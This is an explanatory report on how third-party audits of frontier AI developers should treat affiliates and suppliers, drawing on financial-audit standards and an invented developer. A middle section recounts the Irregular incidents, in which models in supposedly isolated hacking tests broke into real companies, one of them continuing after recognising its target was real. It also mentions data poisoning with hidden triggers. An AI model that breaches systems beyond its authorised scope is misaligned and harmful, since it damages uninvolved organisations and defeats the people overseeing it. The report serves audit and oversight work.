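# Scope limitations and qualified opinions in third-party AI safety audits

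## What a third-party AI safety audit is and whom a developer depends on

In a third-party AI safety audit, outsiders with no stake in the result examine an AI developer, with access to records, systems and staff that the public does not have. They report whether the developer's statements about safety and security are true, or whether its practices meet some standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the term for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They focus on developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

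Most of the vocabulary of AI safety audits comes from financial auditing. Accountants needed it partly because much of what matters about a large company happens at other companies, and the same is true of frontier developers.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants treat an audit as one kind of "assurance engagement". The *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), from APESB, the Australian body that sets ethical standards for accountants, defines the term. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers enough appropriate evidence to express a conclusion about some subject, measured against criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of "intended users", who are people other than the party responsible for the subject. The standard covers assurance work outside historical financial statements, so the definition is not limited to financial subjects.

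Suppose a fictional developer, Ostrand AI, claims that only a short list of its staff can copy its model's weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.) Ostrand is the responsible party. The criteria specify what must be true for the claim to hold, for instance that every account with access appears on an approved list and that a log records every copy. The evidence comes from access logs, system settings, interviews and perhaps an attempted break-in. The intended user might be an insurer, a hospital considering buying the product, or a regulator, none of whom can inspect Ostrand's systems themselves.

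The auditor can also start from a requirement, such as a law that obliges Ostrand to follow its published safety policy. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe combine "verification", which checks whether a particular claim is true, with "evaluation", which measures or analyses systems and the organisations that run them.

AI audits differ most from financial audits in their criteria. Under *AS 3101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, an auditor can give a clean opinion after concluding that the accounts conform to "the applicable financial reporting framework", and accountants have spent decades writing such frameworks. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI systems, and Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with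 frontier AI development?*, found that this was still true in September 2026. An AI auditor may therefore have to agree with the client on what "secure" means before testing anything.

It is also less settled than it looks what evidence an auditor needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors "need access to people, primarily". If he is right, other companies pose a particular difficulty, because Ostrand can instruct only its own engineers to sit for an interview.

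### One model or a whole organisation

Much outside scrutiny of AI consists of evaluating a single model. The evaluator gets access to the model, tests it for behaviors such as writing a working cyberattack or deceiving users, and reports the results. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access, and that they paid comparatively little attention to how the company governs risk.

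An auditor of the organisation tests models and also examines who decides on a release, where the company stores the weights, what it uses its computing hardware for, and which versions of the model exist besides the public one.

The case for the wider view is that a narrow audit can make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a finding that is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. Developers usually have several versions of a model, including research versions, previews for partners, copies in data centres that customers control, and versions fine-tuned (trained further on extra examples) for particular clients. An auditor can correctly find that the public chatbot is tightly controlled and miss a riskier version elsewhere. Similarly, an auditor can find strong defences on the public interface and miss that a thief could take the weights from storage.

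Some of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and they would presumably gain work from broader audits. But the argument doesn't require much trust in them, because its only premise is that the version someone tested can differ from the version that does harm, which is hard to dispute. The argument also applies beyond the company, since another firm may have built the version or may own the storage.

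### How much assurance

Audit conclusions also differ in strength. They can give limited or reasonable assurance, but neither is a guarantee. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner carries out fewer procedures and words the conclusion negatively, roughly "we found nothing to suggest that the claim is false". Reasonable assurance takes more work and leads to a positive statement that the claim holds. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note from Kenya's institute of accountants on a standard for sustainability reporting, describes the distinction this way.

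Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers:

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through its programming interface, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work on several systems and on the company, with staff interviews and records of decisions | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
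| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine any area | Very sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Constant verification designed to catch a developer that is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, AAL-2 close to achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Their sample AAL-1 conclusion is worded negatively, as in limited assurance: in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

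The assurance level affects how an auditor treats outside companies. At AAL-1, auditors take the developer's statements largely at face value, so they would probably accept Ostrand's statement that its cloud provider guards the weights. At AAL-2, they draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence, so some of the evidence about the weights would have to come from the cloud provider or from someone who had examined the provider.

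### What an audit leaves out and how it can end

Two terms that sound alike need separating. A scope exclusion is a party, system or topic that developer and auditor agree in advance to leave out. If Ostrand and its auditor settle at the start that the audit will not cover the version sold to government customers, that is an exclusion. A scope limitation is the auditor's inability to get evidence it needs on something within the audit's scope. If the audit does cover the security of the weights, and the cloud provider refuses to show the auditor its access logs, that is a limitation. (Limited assurance is something else again: a decision, made when planning the work, about how much of it to do.)

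The standard financial examples are close to the second case. PCAOB's *AI 23* (Auditing Interpretation 23) deals with auditors who cannot watch a stock count or confirm with a company's debtors what they owe. Debtors are outside parties with no duty to the auditor, much like a cloud provider. If the auditor can satisfy itself by another procedure, no significant limitation remains.

In AI auditing, the line between an exclusion and a limitation is not yet firm. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and why, and their example reasons include limited resources and denied access. An accountant would often class denied access as a limitation. The difference can also depend on timing, because a developer that expects a supplier to refuse access can propose an exclusion before the work begins.

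An audit ends in one of four kinds of opinion. An unmodified opinion, which US auditors call "unqualified", gives a conclusion without reservation. A qualified opinion gives a conclusion that holds except for a stated matter ("qualified" here means hedged, not competent). An adverse opinion concludes that the claim is wrong or that the developer does not meet the requirement. A disclaimer of opinion states that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. PCAOB's *AS 3105* and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international rules, both use these terms for opinions on financial statements.

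The choice among the four depends partly on whether a matter is material and whether it is pervasive. A matter is material if it is important enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude or do. It is pervasive if it affects so much of the audited subject that an "except for" conclusion would mislead. Both ideas make sense for AI but are harder to apply there. Financial auditors can express many of their doubts as sums of money and compare them with the size of the accounts, whereas an unexamined store of model weights has no obvious price. Brundage and colleagues discuss a similar problem, how large a change in a system should oblige the auditor to look again, and report no consensus.

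### The companies behind a frontier model

Some of the companies a developer depends on are its affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses essentially this definition and includes control through intermediaries.

A parent company can supply money, staff and computing power, and it may make the final decision on whether to release a model. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet. Subsidiaries often serve a particular market and may alter the model to suit it. Brundage and colleagues count any company that significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for instance by further training, as a developer, so these changes can make a subsidiary a developer too.

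The rest are suppliers, which are unaffiliated companies that provide a material input, meaning a product, service or piece of evidence whose failure could make an audited safety claim false. An office caterer is not a supplier by this definition. A cloud provider that rents machines to the developer and also owns shares in it is still a supplier, unless its stake gives it control.

Data contractors hire people to write example answers, rank a model's answers, or label text and images, and the developer trains on the results. In an attack known as data poisoning, someone slips bad examples into this data, which can change how the model behaves. The developer may notice nothing wrong with the finished model.

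Evaluation contractors test a model for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as helping to make a biological weapon. They supply evidence that the developer uses to decide whether to release the model and later shows to its auditor. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work. They have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers sometimes do not name their outside evaluators, so a reader may not know that such a supplier exists.

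A testing firm hired by the auditor is part of the audit team, and the lead auditor is responsible for its work. If the developer hired the firm instead, its test results are part of what the auditor has to check.

Cloud providers rent out chips and storage, guard the buildings and maintain the software that keeps customers' data separate. A developer that rents its machines stores its most valuable asset on equipment that the provider owns and the provider's staff can physically reach.

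Ostrand AI, the invented developer, has no parent company but depends on one company of each other kind. It has a single frontier model. Its wholly owned subsidiary, Ostrand Government, fine-tunes a version that refuses fewer requests, because government customers do security work that the public version would refuse to help with.

| Party (all invented) | Relation to Ostrand | What it supplies | Ostrand's claim that depends on it |
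|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Supplier | Stores the weights and runs the model | Only approved Ostrand staff can copy the weights |
| Ostrand Government | Affiliate | Fine-tunes and sells the government version | Every version passes safety tests before customers get it |
| Data contractor | Supplier | Writes and ranks example answers for training | Nobody has tampered with the training data |
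| Testing contractor | Supplier | Runs dangerous-capability tests on the public model before release | The public model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon |

An auditor could spend months in Ostrand's own offices, find everything there in order, and still be wrong about all four claims.

While audits were voluntary, whoever negotiated the engagement decided how to treat the companies a developer depends on. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first US requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives January 2028 as the earliest start date. Auditors who take on that work will have to decide, before they sign anything, how far to investigate other companies when checking a developer's safety claims.

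## Which outside parties belong inside the audit

An auditor can decide which companies to examine alongside the developer by using a control test, which is based on ownership and covers only the developer's affiliates, or a dependence test, which covers every company whose failure would make one of the developer's safety claims false. The two tests can produce very different lists.

### Control and dependence

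Control is the easier test to apply. Share registers and board appointments settle most cases, so two auditors working separately would probably list the same parties. Group audits, in which one auditor reports on a parent company and its subsidiaries together, also start from ownership. A further practical advantage is that a parent can order its subsidiary to open its files.

For Ostrand AI, the hypothetical developer, the control test includes only Ostrand Government. It excludes the cloud provider, the data contractor and the testing contractor, although three of Ostrand's four safety claims depend on them. The test can also include companies that have no bearing on safety. If Ostrand owned a firm that only leased its offices, the test would include that firm.

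The dependence test includes all four parties and excludes the leasing firm, but the list depends on the wording of the claim being audited. If Ostrand claimed only that its public model passes safety tests, Ostrand Government would drop off the list, even though it sells the version that refuses fewer requests. Applying the test also requires someone to know what the developer depends on. If the data contractor subcontracts half its work to a smaller firm without telling Ostrand, any list Ostrand draws up will omit that firm.

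| Party (all invented) | Control test | Dependence test |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrand Government | In | In, if the claim covers every version |
| Cloud provider | Out | In |
| Data contractor | Out | In |
| Testing contractor | Out | In |
| Subsidiary that leases the offices | In | Out |
| Firm that secretly does half the data contractor's work | Out | In, if anyone knows about it |

Dependence on an outside party is a better guide than control over it to whether the auditor needs to examine it. Control mostly affects how hard it will be to get the evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for a company's own audit department, which sets its priorities from the organisation's risks instead of working through the business units in rotation. The paper covers auditors who report to the company's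 board, but the reasoning applies whoever employs the auditor.

### Four kinds of abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument for looking beyond a single model. They want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit, though they accept that one audit may concentrate on one component if the auditor relates the conclusions to the larger picture. They base their case on four kinds of abstraction error, which they describe mostly as happening inside one company. Each can also arise when the auditor leaves another company out of the audit.

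Portfolio blindness is the mistake of auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Excluding an affiliate from the audit leads directly to this mistake. An auditor who examines Ostrand's public model but not Ostrand Government will accurately describe only the safer of the two versions.

Configuration drift arises because the same model can behave differently depending on its standing instructions, the filters on its input and output, the tools it can use, and the rules that route some requests to other models. Relaxing one filter can change the risk considerably. An auditor errs by treating a test of one configuration as evidence about another, or about the same one several months later. Affiliates and suppliers can both create a mismatch between the configuration tested and the one in use. For example, Ostrand Government could switch to a weaker filter a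 week after the audit, or the testing contractor could run its tests on a set-up that no customer uses.

Some safety properties of individual components also don't hold once the components are combined, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety and security. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it take many steps and use many tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. When two companies build different parts of a system, each may rely on an assumption about the other's part, and nobody may check the two together.

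The remaining error, boundary mismatch, occurs when a company protects its public product well but its training systems or stored weights poorly. Leaving the cloud provider out of the audit makes this error more likely. According to the paper, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

The data contractor doesn't fit any of the four errors well. In each, the auditor is at least right about the part they examined. But if someone has poisoned the training data, the auditor may be wrong even about the model they tested, because a model can behave normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker planted. The four errors help explain why exclusions mislead, but an auditor who used them as a checklist for choosing parties would overlook a supplier that matters.

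They also do not show that an auditor must examine every affiliate and supplier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the company-wide view is hard to achieve in practice. A large developer buys from many firms, so the auditor needs some way to choose which ones to examine.

### A materiality test for each party

One workable method has four steps.

1. State the claim precisely enough that someone could show it to be false. "Our weights are secure" is too vague. "Only approved Ostrand staff can copy the weights of any Ostrand model" will do.
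2. List what the claim depends on, and then the company behind each item. It is safer to follow the weights, the data or the test results from place to place than to start from a list of vendors, which will leave out anyone the developer doesn't pay directly.
3. Suppose that each company fails in the relevant way, whether through carelessness or dishonesty, and ask whether the claim would then be false or lose its support.
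4. Ask whether the developer's own controls would catch that failure, and catch it soon enough to matter. If they would, the auditor can test those controls at the developer and needs much less from the other company. If they would not, the company is material and belongs in the audit.

The cloud provider belongs in the audit because the claim about approved staff would be false if one of the provider's engineers copied Ostrand's weights. If Ostrand encrypted the stored weights and kept the keys itself, a stolen disk would be protected, but the machines ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Ostrand's logs also do not record what the provider's staff do on their side.

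Ostrand's subsidiary, Ostrand Government, could make the claim that every version passes safety tests false by shipping one that hadn't passed. If Ostrand's release system blocks any version without a passing result, the auditor can test the block and spend little time at the subsidiary. If the subsidiary ships its own releases, the auditor has to go there.

It is harder to decide whether the data contractor belongs inside the audit. Ostrand might screen each batch of examples and pay a second firm to check a sample. Those controls would catch sloppy work, but a capable attacker would write examples designed to pass, so the contractor is probably material. The claim itself may also be flawed, because no auditor could establish that "nobody has tampered with the training data". Ostrand could instead claim that it screens every batch for known kinds of tampering, which depends far less on the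 contractor. Narrowing the claim this way is a legitimate way to reduce the scope of an audit, as long as readers see the weaker wording.

A faulty test by the testing contractor could hide an existing danger in Ostrand's public model, leaving Ostrand with a claim it had no grounds for, but the test would not make the model dangerous. Ostrand might catch an incorrect score by rerunning some of the tests itself, if its staff know enough biology.

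The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong because a developer can have controls that would work but that nobody uses. This happened with a testing contractor in 2026.

### Irregular and its customers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests AI models' hacking ability for several large developers, often before release. In its tests, a model attacks simulated companies inside a controlled environment. During 2026, models from four developers reached the internet from Irregular's environments and got into the systems of real companies. Irregular, the party that failed, was a supplier of safety evidence. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues had named its assessments as one of the outside checks that frontier developers were already commissioning.

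The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. All three incidents involved Irregular's environment, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic attributed this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review in July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

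OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August. Irregular had notified it on 29 July that a misconfiguration had given OpenAI's models internet access during a supposedly isolated test, and that a model had broken into a real website. This incident was separate from the better-known attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* makes clear that Irregular had no part in that attack.

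Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and was blunter about the cause. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, and that it was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely. Two days later, Martin (2026) asked whether the fault had affected other customers. Irregular said its investigation was continuing and gave no further details, Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

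The issue had affected at least one more developer, Google, which confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had believed the sites were within the scope of its test and had stopped in all three cases. She said Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that Google also said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers came from one issue. It said it had told the developers in late July and had since fixed every known problem on its side, according to The Business Times' *Google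 joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

#### Who was supposed to check

The companies do not quite agree about who was at fault. Meta attributes the failure to Irregular in its statement. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding, lists things both sides could have done better, and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side expected the tests to run somewhat differently.

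That is one anonymous source, but the published accounts suggest the same thing. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, sets expectations for isolation and monitoring, and exchanges incident notifications with them. That promise suggests its arrangements on those points were not clear. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot say what they required.

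In Brundage and colleagues' terms, these were safe parts that combined unsafely. Telling a model that it has no internet access does no harm if the environment is sealed, and an environment with internet access can be reasonable if the instructions say how the model may use it. But a model that has internet access after being told it doesn't has reason to treat every real company it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Each company probably assumed the other had made sure that the environment matched the instructions.

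Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would have been evidence of what the models can do. That is mostly right, but the developers were still responsible for managing the supplier. The models' conduct also mattered, because one of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

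#### What an auditor at the developer could have found

If an auditor had spent the early summer of 2026 at Anthropic and never contacted Irregular, they could have read the instructions given to the models and the agreement with Irregular. They could also have seen whether the agreement assigned anyone to check the network, and asked whether anyone was reading the records of the test runs.

Those records were the most valuable evidence. Anthropic began reviewing them on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. So an audit of the developer alone could have uncovered the breaches if the auditor had reviewed the test records. An auditor who relied only on the instructions and the contract would probably have reported that the tests ran in isolation.

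Even the more thorough auditor could not have inspected Irregular's network settings or discovered that other developers had the same problem. Customers often have no right to inspect such settings either. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns that safety testing relies heavily on the evaluator's own infrastructure, which in many cases lies outside the customer's scope. The commentary also suggests a question for any buyer of such tests: if the evaluator finds a fault three months later, can it tell which customers' runs used the faulty set-up? An auditor could ask Irregular that, but would need access to Irregular to check the answer.

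The incidents also show why the fourth step of the materiality test includes the words "soon enough". Anthropic's own review caught the failure roughly three months after the first incident. OpenAI and Meta both say they heard from Irregular, which had heard from Anthropic on 27 July. If Anthropic or Google had claimed in June that its outside hacking tests were isolated from the internet, the claim would have been false, and nobody at Irregular or Anthropic would have known.

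A test can leak onto the internet and still measure the model's ability correctly, but in several of the runs that Anthropic describes, the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target at all. A low score from such a run might reflect a broken exercise rather than a harmless model. An auditor relying on a contractor's scores would want to know how many runs had this problem.

Since then, Irregular has described extra work on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments, according to SC Media. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. They include strict lists of permitted network connections, routed through a monitored gateway, and a structured risk assessment before an evaluation begins. Auditors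 can now measure a testing contractor against these practices, which are meant for evaluation firms as well as developers, whoever the firm's customer is.

### Why percentage benchmarks do not transfer

Financial auditors often start judging materiality from a percentage, commonly 5% of pre-tax profit, and then adjust it for the circumstances. This is a sensible starting point for accounts because errors in money can be added together and compared with the profit. For example, overstatements of $2 million and $3 million total $5 million.

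Safety claims have no such total. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken out into real systems. Those six were only about 0.004% of the runs, a trivial share in a set of accounts, but they led to breaches at three organisations. A supplier's share of the developer's spending is also a poor measure of its importance to a safety claim. A cloud provider might receive half of Ostrand's budget and the testing contractor less than 1%, but a claim about biological weapons could depend far more on the contractor.

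Counting copies of the weights is also misleading, since a thief needs only one. Suppose three parties hold a complete set of some Ostrand model's weights: Ostrand itself, its cloud provider and Ostrand Government. Suppose too that their chances of suffering a theft in a given year are 1%, 2% and 10%. (These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for real companies.) If the risks are independent, the chance that all three get through the year safely is the product of their separate chances of doing so, and the chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

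1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.127, or about 12.7%

If the auditor leaves out Ostrand Government, the sum becomes:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.030, or about 3%

The subsidiary holds a third of the copies, but omitting it makes the risk look less than a quarter of its true size. Omitting the cloud provider instead would give 10.9%, much closer to the full figure. The auditor could not have guessed either result from the number of copies or the ownership structure.

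Independence means that a theft at one holder makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful in practice, because all three might run the same flawed software or employ the same security contractor. If the three individual figures are right but thefts tend to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one theft in a year is lower than it would be under independence. It is 10% if the other two holders suffer thefts only in years when Ostrand Government does, and 13% if no two thefts ever happen in the same year. Leaving out Ostrand Government gives between 2% and 3% under any pattern of overlap, so the omission is serious whether or not the risks are independent.

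Shared causes have a larger effect on the chance that thieves strike all three holders in one year. That chance is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10, or one in 50,000, if the risks are independent, and one in 100 if they overlap completely.

The individual figures can also leave out shared causes. If the auditor estimated the 1%, 2% and 10% by looking at each company separately, and a flaw common to all three carries its own 5% yearly chance of leading to a theft, the combined risk rises to about 17%. The fault at Irregular was this kind of shared cause. An auditor working at any one of its four customers would have seen at most a local problem.

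An auditor could rarely defend numbers this exact for a real developer. Estimating rough ranges is still useful, because it forces the auditor to say which party accounts for most of the risk and to notice when the developer has proposed leaving out the weakest one.

### Moving work out of the audit

A developer that knows the boundary of an audit can move models and staff outside it. For example, a month before its audit, Ostrand could transfer its least guarded model, and the team that works on it, to a new company called Ostrand Research. An auditor who examines only the legal entity Ostrand AI would then find that the model is gone and see no problems in what remains.

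The control test covers this simple version because Ostrand Research is an affiliate. Under the Illinois definition, it would still be an affiliate if Ostrand owned it through a chain of holding companies. But Ostrand could instead use a company it doesn't control, such as a joint venture in which it holds 40% or a contractor founded by former employees. Only a dependence test would cover that work, and Ostrand could avoid that test too by changing its claim from "every model we have trained" to "every model that Ostrand AI operates".

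The best protection is probably to attach the claim to the model instead of the company. A claim about "every model built from these weights, whoever builds it" still applies when the work moves to another company. The auditor can then trace the copies and ask who received them. Hardware records also help. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to learn what computing hardware a developer has and how the developer uses it, partly because gaps in those records can be signs of unannounced training runs or attempts to mislead the auditor. If a tenth of Ostrand's chips have no recorded task, the auditor has a reason to look for another company.

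Hardware records have limits, because a new company that rents its own chips would leave little trace in Ostrand's accounts beyond the original transfer of the weights and a drop in usage. An auditor working at the lowest assurance level, who takes most of the developer's statements at face value, would likely miss both.

Many transfers have innocent explanations. Government customers, for instance, may insist on a separate company with security-cleared staff. The auditor does not have to prove a motive, because a model with weak safeguards is just as dangerous in a subsidiary created for good reasons. The auditor can apply the same four steps and ignore intent, unless the developer has lied about it.

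### Where a dependence test stops

The obvious objection to a dependence test is that it has no stopping point, whereas the control test at least produces a finite list. Ostrand depends on its cloud provider, which depends on a chip maker, which depends on factories and their suppliers, and all of them run third-party software.

Real supply chains give the objection some force. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a vendor's environment. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the alleged cause as a chain of breaches at third-party tools, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models. Intruders allegedly got into LiteLLM because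 of fake security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's own providers. If that account is correct, an auditor who examined only Anthropic and its immediate vendor would not have reached the origin of the problem.

Under the fourth step of the materiality test, the auditor has little need to examine the vendor's supplier if there is evidence that the vendor would detect and contain a breach there. The auditor examines a more distant company only when no closer one would catch its failure.

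An auditor can also leave out a party that adds too little risk to matter. If a fourth holder of Ostrand's weights had a yearly risk of 0.1%, the combined risk would rise from 12.7% to 12.8%. No reader would change a decision over that, so the added risk isn't material in the ordinary sense of the word.

Someone has to estimate the 0.1% before anyone has examined the company, and it may be the developer who does so. If Ostrand had put its subsidiary's risk at 1% instead of 10%, the combined figure would have been about 4%, against 3% without the subsidiary, and leaving it out would have looked harmless. So the auditor needs at least a little evidence from outside the developer about every party that could reverse a claim, even those that seem minor. A short questionnaire and a look at past incidents might be enough for most, with full examinations for the few that turn out to matter.

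Deciding where to stop adding outside parties still takes judgement, and a larger budget only allows the audit to cover more of them. The control test removes that judgement by limiting the audit to the corporate group. For Ostrand, that would exclude the company that stores its weights.

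## Using other auditors' reports on suppliers and subsidiaries

The auditor of a frontier developer does not have to examine every company covered by the audit, because another auditor may already have examined some of them. A large cloud provider cannot practically admit thousands of customers' auditors to its data centres, so it hires one auditor and gives customers the resulting report. Subsidiaries often have their own auditors. Financial auditing has separate rules for relying on reports about suppliers and for relying on subsidiaries' auditors. Under both sets of rules, the lead auditor, who signs the final opinion, normally remains responsible for all of it.

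### What a SOC 2 report covers

The usual document for technology suppliers is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In it, a company describes one of its systems and the controls that protect it, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on the description and the controls. The accountant judges the description against the *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) and the controls against the "trust services criteria", both published by the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants. The trust services criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (roughly, whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses which of these five categories the accountant will consider.

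The reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers only whether the controls were well designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period. A recent Type 2 report on the software company OneTrust covered 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Suppose a company's rule is to close the accounts of departing staff within three days. For a Type 1 report, the accountant confirms that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant picks some of the people who left during the period and compares their departure dates with the dates the company closed their accounts.

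METR, a non-profit that supplies developers with safety evidence by testing AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, actually has the three-day rule. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the accounting firm Insight Assurance gives a clean opinion on the design of the controls around METR's evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025. The opinion covers only the security category. A developer's auditor could learn from the report that METR had sensible rules for protecting confidential models, but not whether staff followed them or whether METR's test scores were right.

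The criteria may soon change. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, describes a proposal that would cut them from 61 to 50 for engagements beginning on or after 31 December 2027. The first audits under the Illinois law can start in January 2028, so those auditors may receive some supplier reports that use the old criteria and others that use the new ones.

### Carving out a supplier or including it

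A company with a SOC 2 report usually has suppliers of its own, which accountants call subservice organisations. Its management can choose between two ways of covering them. Under the carve-out method, the company leaves the supplier's controls out of its description and the accountant doesn't examine them. The company must still describe what the supplier does and what types of control it expects the supplier to have, according to *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests the controls at both companies and gives an opinion on both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*.

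The inclusive method is better for the reader, but it requires the supplier to cooperate. Ciferi, a vendor that publishes guides for auditors, says carve-outs are common because independent suppliers are reluctant to let the accountant examine them. Ciferi is writing about reports on financial controls, but a small AI company would be unlikely to find it easier to get its cloud provider to take part in an examination.

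METR excluded Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its platform, from the audit's scope. Insight Assurance therefore concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed if AWS applied the controls METR assumed. METR lists two such controls, the physical security of the data centres and the destruction of old hardware. It lists no assumptions about which AWS engineers can reach a customer's running machines or how AWS keeps customers' data apart.

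The two assumed controls also seem inconsistent with another sentence in METR's description, in which AWS is "responsible for designing and configuring the METR processing system architecture within AWS". If AWS did that work, its controls over configuration would matter at least as much as its physical security. The sentence may well just be loosely worded, since cloud customers normally configure their own systems, but an auditor relying on the report would have to ask who did the work.

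An auditor should also read the list of software. METR uses Auth0 to manage identities and Datadog to monitor its systems, but it treats only AWS as a subservice organisation. A failure at Auth0 could plausibly let an outsider log in. A company preparing a SOC 2 report decides which suppliers its controls depend on, but the developer's auditor may decide differently when applying the materiality test to the developer's safety claims.

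A supplier's audit report can also carve out that supplier's own suppliers. In the SOC 2 report on its Apigee product, Google relied on other companies for the underlying computing infrastructure (Google, 2023). Another assumption in the report concerns complementary user entity controls, which are things the customer has to do for the supplier's controls to work. Google described these controls as necessary, but its accountant did not examine them. For example, even if a cloud provider's storage is flawless, a customer can lose files by sharing an administrator's password.

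The AICPA's SOC 2 examination lets management carve out a supplier, but its examination of a company's entire cybersecurity programme does not. According to a comparison of the two published by the US Department of Labor (2022), management in the second examination is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that outside parties perform, and must address them all in its description. An audit of a safety claim ought to follow this second model, because a claim like Ostrand's, that its weights are secure, applies wherever the weights are.

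### The rules for relying on a supplier's report

ISA 402 is the international standard on suppliers. Its US counterpart for public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, calls the supplier a service organisation, the supplier's auditor the service auditor, and the customer's auditor the user auditor. In an AI audit, the user auditor would be the lead auditor.

Under ISA 402, the auditor first tries to understand the supplier's services from the customer's own records, such as contracts and manuals. If those are not enough, the guide *Audit of an entity using a service organization* (2023) lists four other options: get a Type 1 or Type 2 report, ask the supplier for specific information through the customer, visit the supplier and carry out procedures there, or have another auditor carry out those procedures.

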